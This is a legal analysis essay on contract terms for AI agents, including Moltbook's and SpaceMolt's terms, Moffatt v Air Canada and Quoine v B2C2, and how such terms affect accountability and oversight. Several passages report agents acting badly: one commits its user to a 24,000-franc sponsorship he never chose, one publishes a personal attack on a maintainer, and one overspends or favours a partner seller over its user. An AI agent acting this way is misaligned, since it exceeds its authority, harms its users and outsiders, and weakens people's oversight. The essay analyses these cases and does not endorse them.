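# Contract rights for AI agents and their effect on accountability and oversight

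## What it means to give an AI agent rights by contract

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting, buying or hiring, with little step-by-step instruction. Its operator is the person or company that starts it and gives it its task. Some online platforms now give AI agents duties, permissions or even the status of a contracting party in their terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. Such terms might clarify who is responsible when an agent does damage and who can switch it off. They might also let everyone involved blame the agent, which has no money and cannot appear in court.

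Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely available agents and included only systems that work without continuous user input, pursue broad goals over several steps, change things in the world through tools, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes drones and robots. It covers any system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, and most of the legal problems start with that lack of approval.

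### Acts that nobody decided on

When someone asks a chatbot to draft an email, reads the draft and sends it, few steps separate the decision from its consequence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts this with asking an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter payment details and buy the ticket, and neither the user nor the developer may be able to reconstruct why it chose as it did.

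In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek a place at Davos, but nobody had chosen the sponsorship.

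Heyneman at least was easy to find. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh describes an agent that published a personal attack on him in February 2026, after he had rejected its code. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. When the agent reported a comment, the operator had usually told it to respond without asking. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI. Nobody could establish that a person had decided on the attack, or name the person who had set the agent running.

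Harm can be even harder to trace when agents deal mostly with one another. If an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, each with its own operator, the harm may not trace back to any one person's choices, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). The paper adds that somebody chose to run the platform without moderation, and that a court could examine that choice.

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small online shop opens an account for an AI agent on a social platform and tells the agent to win customers. The owner does not read its posts. The agent publishes a false claim that a rival manufacturer's child seats failed a safety test. A retailer sees the post and cancels an order, and the manufacturer loses $100,000. The manufacturer is an outsider, meaning someone who is harmed by an agent but never signed the contract that governs it.

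### What a contract does, and for whom

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. English and American courts judge whether people have agreed by their outward words and conduct. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli, 2019) cites the American judge Learned Hand, who said that a party is ordinarily bound by the usual meaning of its words, even if twenty bishops testify that it privately meant something else. This test suits machines surprisingly well, because an agent can produce every outward sign of agreement, as the Davos agent did, and no one needs to ask what, if anything, went on inside it.

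Besides showing outward signs of agreement, each party to a contract must have capacity, the legal ability to bind itself. Children and some adults with serious mental disabilities lack it for certain contracts. A company has it and exercises it through people. An AI agent lacks it today because the law does not treat the agent as a person. Linarelli argues that a future AI with general, human-like abilities could be a party in its own right, but concedes that contract law may be unable to settle the prior question of who counts as a person. If that is right, a platform and an operator cannot make an agent a party to their contract by agreeing that it is one. When a platform's terms attribute a promise to "the agent", either the operator has made that promise or nobody has.

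Trade through software does not depend on solving this. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that American law already gives effect to deals made by electronic agents, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar frameworks, and treats the program as an extension of the person using it. Agency law, which governs when one party's acts bind another, handles the harder cases.

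Contracts normally bind only the people who made them, because the obligation comes from their consent. The shop owner and the platform can, within limits, divide a loss between themselves however they like, but they cannot bind the manufacturer to that arrangement. Many legal systems let an outsider enforce a promise made for the outsider's benefit, but an agreement between two people cannot take away a third person's right to sue.

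Contracts divide liability mainly through two kinds of clause. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found both kinds. Users of Replit, a coding platform, must cover any loss that Replit suffers from their use of it. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Treude also found that users of the nine tools generally get rights in the output and are responsible for its correctness and legality, however much of the work the agent did alone.

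Suppose the manufacturer sues the platform for the $100,000 and wins, and the shop owner has given the platform an indemnity like Replit's. The platform pays the manufacturer and claims the $100,000 from the shop owner. If the shop owner has only $15,000, the platform is left $85,000 short. If the shop owner instead sues the company that supplied the AI model, and had paid $60 for the service, a cap like Anthropic's limits recovery to $100. Neither clause reduces what the manufacturer can claim, because the manufacturer didn't agree to them.

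The general law determines the basis of the manufacturer's claim. For English law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, addresses this in its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the statement, *AI liability*, people either take on responsibility voluntarily, mostly by contract, or have it imposed by law, mostly through negligence. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a sufficiently foreseeable loss caused by the breach. The taskforce expects contract to settle most disputes among the companies that build and supply AI. Outsiders will usually have to rely on negligence or on other rules that need no agreement, such as those on defamation.

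### Permission, right and personhood

Talk of "rights" for AI agents runs together three things that have very different consequences.

A permission is something a platform lets an agent do. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), an agent working inside a user's account has only derivative authority, meaning that it acts for the account holder, within what the account holder has allowed, and has no independent right to enter. If the platform deletes a shop's agent, the agent has no grounds for complaint.

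A contract right is a claim that a court will enforce because the parties agreed to it. If the platform promised in its terms to give thirty days' notice before removing an agent, and then removed it overnight, the shop owner could sue for breach. The promise concerns the agent, and the terms may even describe the notice as the agent's entitlement, but a human or a company holds the right.

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or owe duties in one's own name. The legal theorist Visa Kurki treats it as a bundle of positions that lawmakers can assemble differently for different purposes, and *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) adopts this account for AI. A newborn child, for example, can inherit a house and, with an adult conducting the case, claim damages from a driver who injures it. But it cannot sign a lease, and nobody expects it to perform duties.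 Chesterman recalls that when New York judges refused personhood to chimpanzees on the ground that rights go with duties, critics replied that infants have rights without being expected to perform duties.

Giving an AI agent duties without the other parts of legal personality is more problematic. Chesterman considers a driverless car that is a legal person. After a crash, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which Chesterman calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. A duty does little for an injured person unless someone can sue its holder and collect. Chesterman accepts that states could give AI systems full or partial legal personality, but thinks they should not do so for now. One of the milder options in the same work is an "agency status", under which an AI system could act on behalf of humans but never in its own name.

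An AI system could also gain legal personality gradually, without any legislature declaring it a legal person. *A Conceptual Framework for Legal Personality and Its Application to AI*, by Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor, describes the steps. First, courts and legislators give legal effect to the contracts that an AI system makes, although the resulting rights and duties still belong to its owners or users. Next, the law partly shields those people, for example by capping their liability. Finally, the owners stand to lose only the resources they have committed to the system, provided there is no fraud and they comply with the contract terms. The paper suggests that the move to full legal personality is then well under way, because liability for what the system does is limited to a separate fund.

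The cap on liability can leave the outsider with most of the loss. If the shop owner has committed $10,000 to the agent, the manufacturer collects at most $10,000 and bears the other $90,000. Without the cap, the shop owner would owe the full $100,000. Limited liability in company law works similarly, since owners lose only what they put in. Diana Mocanu, who builds on this account in *Degrees of AI Personhood*, suggests that such a scheme may need compulsory insurance.

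### Accountability and oversight

Accountability means that someone can make an identifiable party explain a harm, pay for it or take punishment for it. Oversight means that someone has both the information and the power to inspect, correct or stop the agent. An arrangement can supply one without the other, so it helps to break them into five questions:

- Who can be named?
- Whom can an outsider sue?
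- What money stands behind the claim?
- Who had reason to prevent the harm?
- Who can inspect and stop the agent?

AI agents can be hard to identify. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Six of the 30 used web identifiers and addresses that resemble those of an ordinary person's browser. Better technical identification would help only partly. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it access, but not who bears legal responsibility for it, a problem they call the "legal attribution gap".

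An AI system has no legal personality, so the manufacturer must bring any claim against a person or a company. Once it has a name, English law looks fairly helpful. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a publisher, in defamation, is anyone who took part in or authorised the publication. That is more likely to cover someone who checks the output before it appears, or who deploys the AI to publish statements in the course of business. The shop owner never checked anything but did set the agent to post for the shop, so the manufacturer would have a decent argument that the owner is a publisher. The rule on checking looks awkward for operators whose purpose is less obviously publishing, since reading the posts may increase their exposure.

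Even a good legal claim is worth little against a judgment-proof defendant, meaning one with too little money for a court award to matter. A shop owner with $15,000 is nearly judgment-proof. The platform and the model's developer probably have the money, but the manufacturer would need a legal ground for holding them liable. The UK taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses of it.

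Who had reason to prevent a harm matters both for assigning blame afterwards and for encouraging care beforehand, since people take more care when they expect to pay. They must also be able to foresee the danger, and scholars disagree about how far foreseeability settles liability. Blycha and colleagues argue that the law requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable to anyone deploying one. Yao agrees that this helps to establish a duty but doubts that it helps a court decide how to split the blame between a user and a developer, neither of whom could have predicted the particular chain of events. California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

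The power to stop the agent is separate, and several parties may share it. The shop owner can switch the agent off, the platform can close its account, and the model's developer can cut off access. The manufacturer has the most reason to want the agent stopped but can only ask them to do it. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four had none despite running autonomously. With customisable business agents, the platform and the customer who configures the agent do not fully see or control each other's contributions. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could have stopped it but left it running for six days after the post. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

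### Two hypotheses about contract terms

One hope is that contract terms can supply a responsible party where there was none. Companies are abstractions too, and the law made them reachable by requiring registration, a designated agent and a physical headquarters. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly presents AI personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", which gives people somewhere to send a complaint. Platform terms could do something similar without any personhood. If a platform let an agent post only after a human had proved an identity and accepted responsibility for it, Shambaugh would have had that person's name within a day. Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious measure, a registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons and lets them revoke its authority.

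One worry is that contract terms can place blame on an AI agent that cannot bear it. Chesterman fears that developers will build autonomy into their systems and then disclaim control, sheltering behind the synthetic "person" as shareholders shelter behind a company. Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* takes a middle position and would allow AI limited recognition in high-stakes fields such as finance and medical diagnostics, as long as humans remain ultimately accountable.

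Both hypotheses are subject to the rule that a contract binds only the parties who made it. A clause making the operator responsible does not by itself give the manufacturer a right to sue. It helps the manufacturer mostly by providing the name and address of an operator it could already sue under the general law. Such a clause would not have helped Shambaugh if nobody had checked who the operator was.

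The same rule weakens the hypothesis that contract rights reduce accountability. Terms that make the agent "solely responsible" for its posts don't change the manufacturer's claim against the shop owner. Such a clause would cost the manufacturer money only if something else also happened. The platform might stop recording who its operators are, since on paper it no longer needs to know. The manufacturer might believe the clause and drop its claim. Or a legislature might make the clause law, with a liability cap of the kind Novelli and co-authors describe, which would limit the manufacturer's $100,000 claim to whatever the agent had in its account.

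## An airline's chatbot and the rule that the operator answers

When no special terms govern an agent, courts hold whoever put it to use responsible for what it does. The case people usually cite for this concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that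 the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided Moffatt's small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would excuse a company from almost all liability, since a company can act only through such people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often attribute those words to Air Canada, but they are Rivers's reading of its argument. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline was responsible for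 everything on the site, he wrote, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Rivers then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an inaccurate statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found the reliance reasonable because he saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fare would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02.

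It was a small case in which Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and nobody developed the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The facts were also easy, since the airline's own chatbot had misdescribed the airline's own prices to a customer. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never filed the relevant pages, so Rivers found that it had not proved any contractual defence. If it had produced a clause disclaiming the chatbot's errors, he would have had a harder decision. The case is good authority for the default rule that the operator answers for its chatbot, but it gives little guidance on how far a company can contract out of that rule.

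### Contracts that nobody read

Air Canada's chatbot only gave information. When software buys and sells, someone may object that no contract exists because the supposed parties never knew about it. American law dealt with this objection in 1999 with the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute for states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

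The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start or respond to an action without anyone reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, enacts this rule. According to the drafters' official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If a company's computer orders more stock whenever supplies run low, the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it. Under a rule like this, Heyneman could not have avoided the Davos sponsorship merely on the ground that he was asleep.

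The comments justify the rule by comparing an electronic agent to a tool. People generally answer for the results of the tools they use, because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters knew this might change if programs became able to learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, so they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to reflect those abilities. They did not say whether such a program should bind its user more or less firmly.

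The comments attribute a record to "the person operating or programing the machine", which leaves open who is responsible when the operator and the programmer are different. This matters more today than it did in 1999, when the operator and the programmer of a bookseller's automated website were usually the same business. The shop owner whose agent posts about child seats did not program anything, and the developer that built the model does not know the shop exists.

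The Act gives more protection to people who make mistakes than to operators whose machines make them. Someone who orders 1,000 widgets instead of 100 from an automated seller can cancel if the system offered no chance to correct the error, as long as they report it promptly, return or destroy what they received as the seller instructs, and have not benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right by contract, but can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen. When the seller's own electronic agent makes a mistake, the seller generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

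### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how much help that law gives. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold automatically. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's software sold ether for bitcoin in 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.

Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program also placed most of the market's standing orders, so without it the list of available offers slowly emptied. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price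 of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when the list of offers was empty. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth around 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible, so it argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. A court will let a party out of a contract for such a mistake only if the other side knew about it or, under a more flexible rule in Singapore, should have known and behaved unconscionably. But everyone involved learned of the trades only afterward.

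The majority solved this by looking at the programmer's state of mind. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so a court could trace the output back to the person who had set up the program. The majority asked whether Boonen, when he chose the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect his system and had not thought in any detail about how such a trade might happen. The trades stood, and B2C2 was entitled to the proceeds from Quoine.

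Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He found the answer in Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, traders who use computers do not accept the risk of being held to a bargain that anyone could see resulted from a malfunction. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, partly because nobody had shown that this would harm B2C2 or a third party.

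The majority's test works because somebody chose the number 10. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same instruction, and often no person has chosen what it does. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". If a court asked what the shop owner knew about the child-seat post, it would find only a one-line instruction to win customers, and the developer's engineers would know even less.

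Part of the majority's approach does carry over. The majority counted what the programmer or the person running the program knew, up to the time the contract was made. An operator who notices that an agent is exploiting someone's error and leaves it running could not plead ignorance. Unfortunately, this also gives operators a reason not to monitor their agents. Mance's test avoids the problem because it does not depend on what anyone noticed.

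### Is an AI agent anybody's agent?

Agency law seems to offer a way to supply the missing knowledge. When a business (the "principal") acts through a human agent, it answers for what the agent does within the agent's authority, and the law generally treats it as knowing what the agent knows about the job. If B2C2 had employed a human trader who saw that the price was absurd, the law would have treated B2C2 as knowing that too.

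Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, argues that this law does not fit AI agents. According to *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik's (2026) review of her article, she regards agentic AI as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and "not the common law agent of either". Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty, is subject to the principal's control, and may have to compensate the principal or third parties, so it needs assets of its own. Software, however sophisticated, has no legal capacity to do any of this.

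Adrian McCullagh reaches a similar conclusion after comparing British, Australian and American law. In his abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog under the title *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he treats "AI agent" as a technological label with no legal meaning, because an AI system cannot give legal assent, take on duties of loyalty, hold property or bear responsibility.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes how personal liability and the duty of loyalty are weakened when software replaces a human agent. If someone authorises a human agent to spend $100 on a delivery and the agent spends $150, the agent owes the extra $50 if spending it was beyond the agent's authority. The risk of owing money makes a person careful, but it does not deter software. A shopping agent might also find an item at $425 and buy it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal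 with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the user of the software may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Riedl and Desai want developers to build in loyalty to the user and disclosure of whom the agent is acting for, so that liability falls on the right party. That is a sensible aim for engineers, but it does not remove the need for someone who can pay.

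DeMott would still borrow from agency law in places. One candidate is apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent may act for a principal because of something the principal has said or done. An operator who presents an AI agent to the public as its representative could not then rely on secret instructions that the agent had exceeded. Mik doubts that this adds much, because if the agent is a tool, its user is responsible anyway. The doctrine also assumes that the outsider sees two parties, but a customer dealing with a shopping bot on a retailer's website probably sees only the retailer, just as Rivers saw only the airline.

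They also disagree about whether operators should be treated as knowing what their AI knows. DeMott suggests that this could simplify litigation, since outsiders struggle to prove what went on inside an opaque system. Mik replies that the rule was made for human minds, and that it is hard to extract "knowledge" from a neural network. Taken far enough, the rule would treat a shop owner as knowing everything the model could have inferred. Mik's worry seems right for the model's training data, but it is weaker for a message that the agent received and logged on the shop's behalf, because a court could read it.

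A human or a company may be a legal agent even if the software is not. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* notes that a company providing a shopping agent might count as its customer's agent, with a duty to act in the customer's best interests, and that some providers' terms already describe the relationship this way. If courts accepted this, people like the shop owner could sue the provider, which often has far more money than they do.

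### Where the default fails

It is easy to hold Air Canada responsible for a chatbot on its own website. The case for holding an operator responsible is weaker when the operator could not have foreseen what the agent did or when a hacker had taken over the agent. The rule is of little use when nobody can find the operator.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a proposal by a scholar named Oliver that would bind operators even to terms they did not foresee. Anyone who set up an AI program to make contracts would be treated as having made an open offer on whatever terms the program reached, so courts would not have to decide what a machine believed. Lauren Scholz objects that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a promise. The UN's model law on automated contracting takes a middle course, in the firm's summary. The operator is not responsible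 for an action it could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. That would probably protect the car dealer whose chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new car. It would do less for ordinary buyers whose agents overspend. In one study the firm cites, shopping agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, but a seller does not normally know the buyer's budget. As such results become common knowledge, operators will also find it harder to call overspending unexpected.

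Operators have a better excuse when their AI system is hacked. McCullagh argues that developers and operators are ordinarily liable for what a hijacked system does only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. A criminal's intervention can break the chain of causation between the operator's conduct and the loss. He concludes that existing law leaves a gap for victims, which lawmakers might fill with compulsory insurance or strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault.

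The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* would not help the manufacturer recover its $100,000 loss, since it covers dealings between parties and a false post about a rival is not one. *Moffatt* helps only in that the shop owner is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the agent is responsible for itself. Negligent misrepresentation is a poor fit because the retailer, not the manufacturer, relied on the post, and the manufacturer was never the shop's customer. The manufacturer would do better with defamation, which in English law does not generally require proof that the publisher knew the statement was false. A claim for malicious falsehood would require malice, so the court would again have to look for somebody's state of mind.

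Even if the manufacturer wins the full $100,000 for defamation, it can collect only the shop owner's $15,000. An operator as rich as an airline could pay the full amount. If a hacker wrote the post, the manufacturer may have to prove that the owner's security was poor, using records that the owner or the platform holds. If the security was good, the manufacturer probably collects nothing from the owner and has to look for the hacker. And if the owner opened the account under a false name, as the operator who stayed anonymous to Shambaugh might have done, the manufacturer has a good claim but nobody to sue. A creditor who cannot reach a shipowner can have the ship seized and sold, but an AI agent may have nothing worth selling.

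The default does give operators a limited reason to supervise their agents. The shop owner can lose no more than $15,000, even if the agent causes $100,000 of harm. Platforms could ask for a deposit or insurance before letting an agent post, or use their terms to make the operator bear the loss, so the terms of agent platforms such as Moltbook and SpaceMolt are worth reading closely. The manufacturer still cannot inspect the agent's instructions or switch it off without a court order.

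## Moltbook and SpaceMolt, platforms that wrote agents into their terms

Moltbook is a discussion site, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Many of its agents use OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the operator's own computer and can reach files and messaging apps, as Huamani explained in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026). The operator usually gives the agent a personality and tells it to join. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook*, the site was based on the idea that agents represent humans but also have a "life of their own". Consistent with this idea, its first terms made agents responsible for what they posted.

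In March, Meta bought the site and hired Schlicht and the co-founder, Ben Parr. Meta said Moltbook would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", Fortune (2026) reported. Within days, the site had new terms that put all responsibility on users. Business Insider reported the change on 16 March, according to DigitalToday.

### The two versions of Moltbook's terms

The January terms had five short rules. The comparison below follows Shapiro's *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (2026), except for the wording on autonomy and intention. That wording comes from AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which summarizes a report in The Verge.

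| Subject | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' posts | The agent is responsible | The user is "solely responsible" |
| Agents' legal status | Not addressed | No "legal eligibility" |
| The user's role | Monitor and manage the agent | Answer for everything it does or fails to do, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and whether or not anyone intended it |
| Minimum age | None | 13, or younger with a parent's or guardian's agreement |
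| Accuracy of posts | No warning | No guarantee, and users agree not to substitute posts for their own judgement |

"Legal eligibility" is not a standard legal term. Shapiro takes it to mean legal standing, and DigitalToday renders it as legal rights. Websites often use "eligibility" to mean who may open an account, so Meta may only have meant that an agent cannot be a party to the terms. On any of these readings, the sentence takes nothing away from agents, because they had no legal status in January either, and the important change is to the user's position.

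Meta also made sure that users agreed to the new terms. *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), a blog post, quotes a user named Prakash, who reported that Moltbook had cancelled every agent's API key, the secret code that lets an agent post. To get a new key, an operator had to pass human verification and accept the terms. That would make it hard for an operator to claim later that only the agent had agreed.

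No dispute under either version seems to have reached a court, so the only guide to how a judge would treat the terms is ordinary contract law.

### The child-seat post on Moltbook

Suppose the shop owner's agent publishes its false claim about the child seats on Moltbook while the January terms are in force, and the manufacturer loses $100,000. Under those terms the agent is "responsible", but the manufacturer cannot sue software. (Artificial Lawyer dismissed a supposed lawsuit by an agent against a human as a stunt for the same reason.) The manufacturer probably cannot enforce the owner's duty to monitor the agent either, even though the owner is a person and has $15,000. The owner owes that duty to Moltbook, and a court is unlikely to find that a short house rule was meant to let outsiders sue.

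The manufacturer could still use the rule as evidence in a negligence claim. If the owner argued that nobody can be expected to read everything an agent posts, the manufacturer could reply that the owner had joined a site whose rules required this kind of supervision. If the manufacturer won, it would collect the owner's $15,000, the same amount it would collect from a win if Moltbook had no terms.

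Under the March terms the manufacturer is in much the same position. The owner's agreement to be "solely responsible" is with Moltbook and nobody else. Some companies state this limit explicitly. Treude quotes the terms of Sourcegraph, a coding tool, which settle who owns the tool's output "as between the parties". Moltbook's clause has the same limit without those words. The word "solely" also doesn't protect Moltbook from claims by the manufacturer.

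The clause does matter between Moltbook and the owner. Suppose the manufacturer sues them both, and Moltbook wins but spends $30,000 on lawyers. Under the January terms, Moltbook could recover that money only by showing that the owner had failed to monitor the agent and that this failure had caused the expense. Under the March terms, it could argue that the owner had taken on the whole cost of the agent's behaviour, though a court might want clearer wording than "responsible" to find an indemnity. If Moltbook succeeded, it and the manufacturer would both have claims on the owner's $15,000. Sharing the money in proportion to their claims would give the manufacturer about $11,500 and Moltbook about $3,500, so a clause that seems to help the manufacturer could reduce what it recovers by about $3,500.

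### What Moltbook escapes

In the United States, Moltbook's main protection against the manufacturer is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. This defeats most defamation claims against social media companies. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* quotes the statute's definition of a content provider, which covers "any person or entity" responsible for the information, even partly.

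An AI agent is probably neither a person nor an entity, so the January terms gave claimants an argument against Moltbook. If the agent alone was responsible for a post, then no other "person or entity" had supplied it, and Moltbook could not avoid liability by pointing to one. The argument is weak, because a human set up the agent on a human's computer, and a court would give that more weight than a label in the site's rules. The March terms remove the argument by naming the user as the responsible party.

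The shop owner might try a similar argument, since Section 230 protects users of websites as well as the companies that run them. The owner would have to convince the court that the agent was a separate person or entity that supplied the post. Rivers rejected much the same idea about Air Canada's chatbot.

JD Supra's *Social Links* asks whether a service designed to generate conversation autonomously is hosting speech or creating it. Moltbook looks more like a host, because operators bring their own agents and the AI models run elsewhere. Meta would have a harder time arguing that it is only a host if it also supplied the agents. Meta also has far more money than a site that Schlicht started as an experiment, so Moltbook became worth suing at about the time its terms made users solely responsible for their agents.

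### SpaceMolt and the agent as a party

SpaceMolt is a multiplayer online game, with ships, trading and factions, designed mainly for AI agents. Its developers went further than Moltbook by writing agents into the contract as possible parties. SpaceMolt's *Terms of Use* (2026), dated 1 February, defines "you" as "either an individual, an AI agent, or a legal entity", and anyone or anything that connects to the game server accepts the terms. Agents must meet the same standards as human players, and operators are responsible for their agents' behaviour.

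These provisions fit together badly, because if the agent is the party to the contract, the operator can say that it never agreed to be responsible for anything. An operator who told an agent to find a game might never have seen the terms, which appear to treat the agent as the one who accepted them. In the United States, the rule on electronic agents would probably defeat this argument by making the operator the party anyway, so naming the agent only lets the operator raise it.

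GitHub, the site where programmers share code, avoids the problem. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a human who sets up an automated "machine account" there must accept the terms on its behalf and remains ultimately responsible for what it does.

If the child-seat claim appeared on SpaceMolt's in-game forum and the retailer read it there, the manufacturer would struggle to find a defendant. The terms hold the operator responsible, but they require only a unique username to register, not the operator's name. The developers do not give their names either. They call themselves the "SpaceMolt DevTeam", list no company name or postal address, and direct questions about the terms to the game's forum or Discord server.

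The agent has no money to pay a claim either. Everything it collects in the game, including its ships and credits, belongs to SpaceMolt. The developers exclude liability for "indirect" and "consequential" damages, which might well cover a cancelled order, but the exclusion binds only players. The terms include no indemnity, so if the manufacturer managed to sue the developers and won, they would have to persuade a court that an operator who is "responsible" must reimburse them.

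SpaceMolt also makes players responsible for all activity under their accounts. Suppose someone steals the shop owner's access token and publishes the post. Read literally, the terms make the owner responsible to SpaceMolt for it. The manufacturer, however, would probably have no claim against the owner unless the owner had been careless with the token. An operator can therefore be responsible to the platform under its terms without being liable to the outsider who was harmed.

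### A duty, or a reason to close the account

When someone owes a legal duty, someone else can sue over a breach. If the shop owner agrees to pay Moltbook $500 for advertising and does not pay, Moltbook can sue for the $500. Moltbook could not sue an agent under its January rule that agents are responsible for their posts. It could delete the post or close the agent's account, so in practice the rule served as grounds for doing so.

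The same goes for SpaceMolt's statement that agents must meet the standards set for human players. A human player who defames someone risks losing the account and being sued, while an agent risks only the account. SpaceMolt could remove the agent even without this rule, because it may suspend anyone immediately, without notice, for conduct that it believes breaks the terms, harms others or is "otherwise objectionable". An agent that had kept every rule could therefore still be removed. Its "duties" under such a contract mostly reflect the platform's freedom to remove it, rather than obligations it owes.

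Suspension still helps the manufacturer, which wants the false claim taken down before another retailer reads it. Moltbook cancelled every API key in March, which shows how quickly a platform can stop all its agents from posting. But a suspended agent keeps running on its operator's computer and can keep posting elsewhere. Amazon, by contrast, requires agents to stop on request, though only for its own purposes.

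Closing an account does little to deter an operator who can easily open another. In January, Moltbook's rules allowed each person only one agent, but teiss reports that simple automated requests could register an effectively unlimited number. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That average probably overstates how many a typical owner had. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed an agent to register a million accounts, and if the total includes those, the average for everyone else is nearer 30. Even an operator with 30 agents would hardly notice losing one. Human verification, which came with the March terms, should make replacements harder to obtain.

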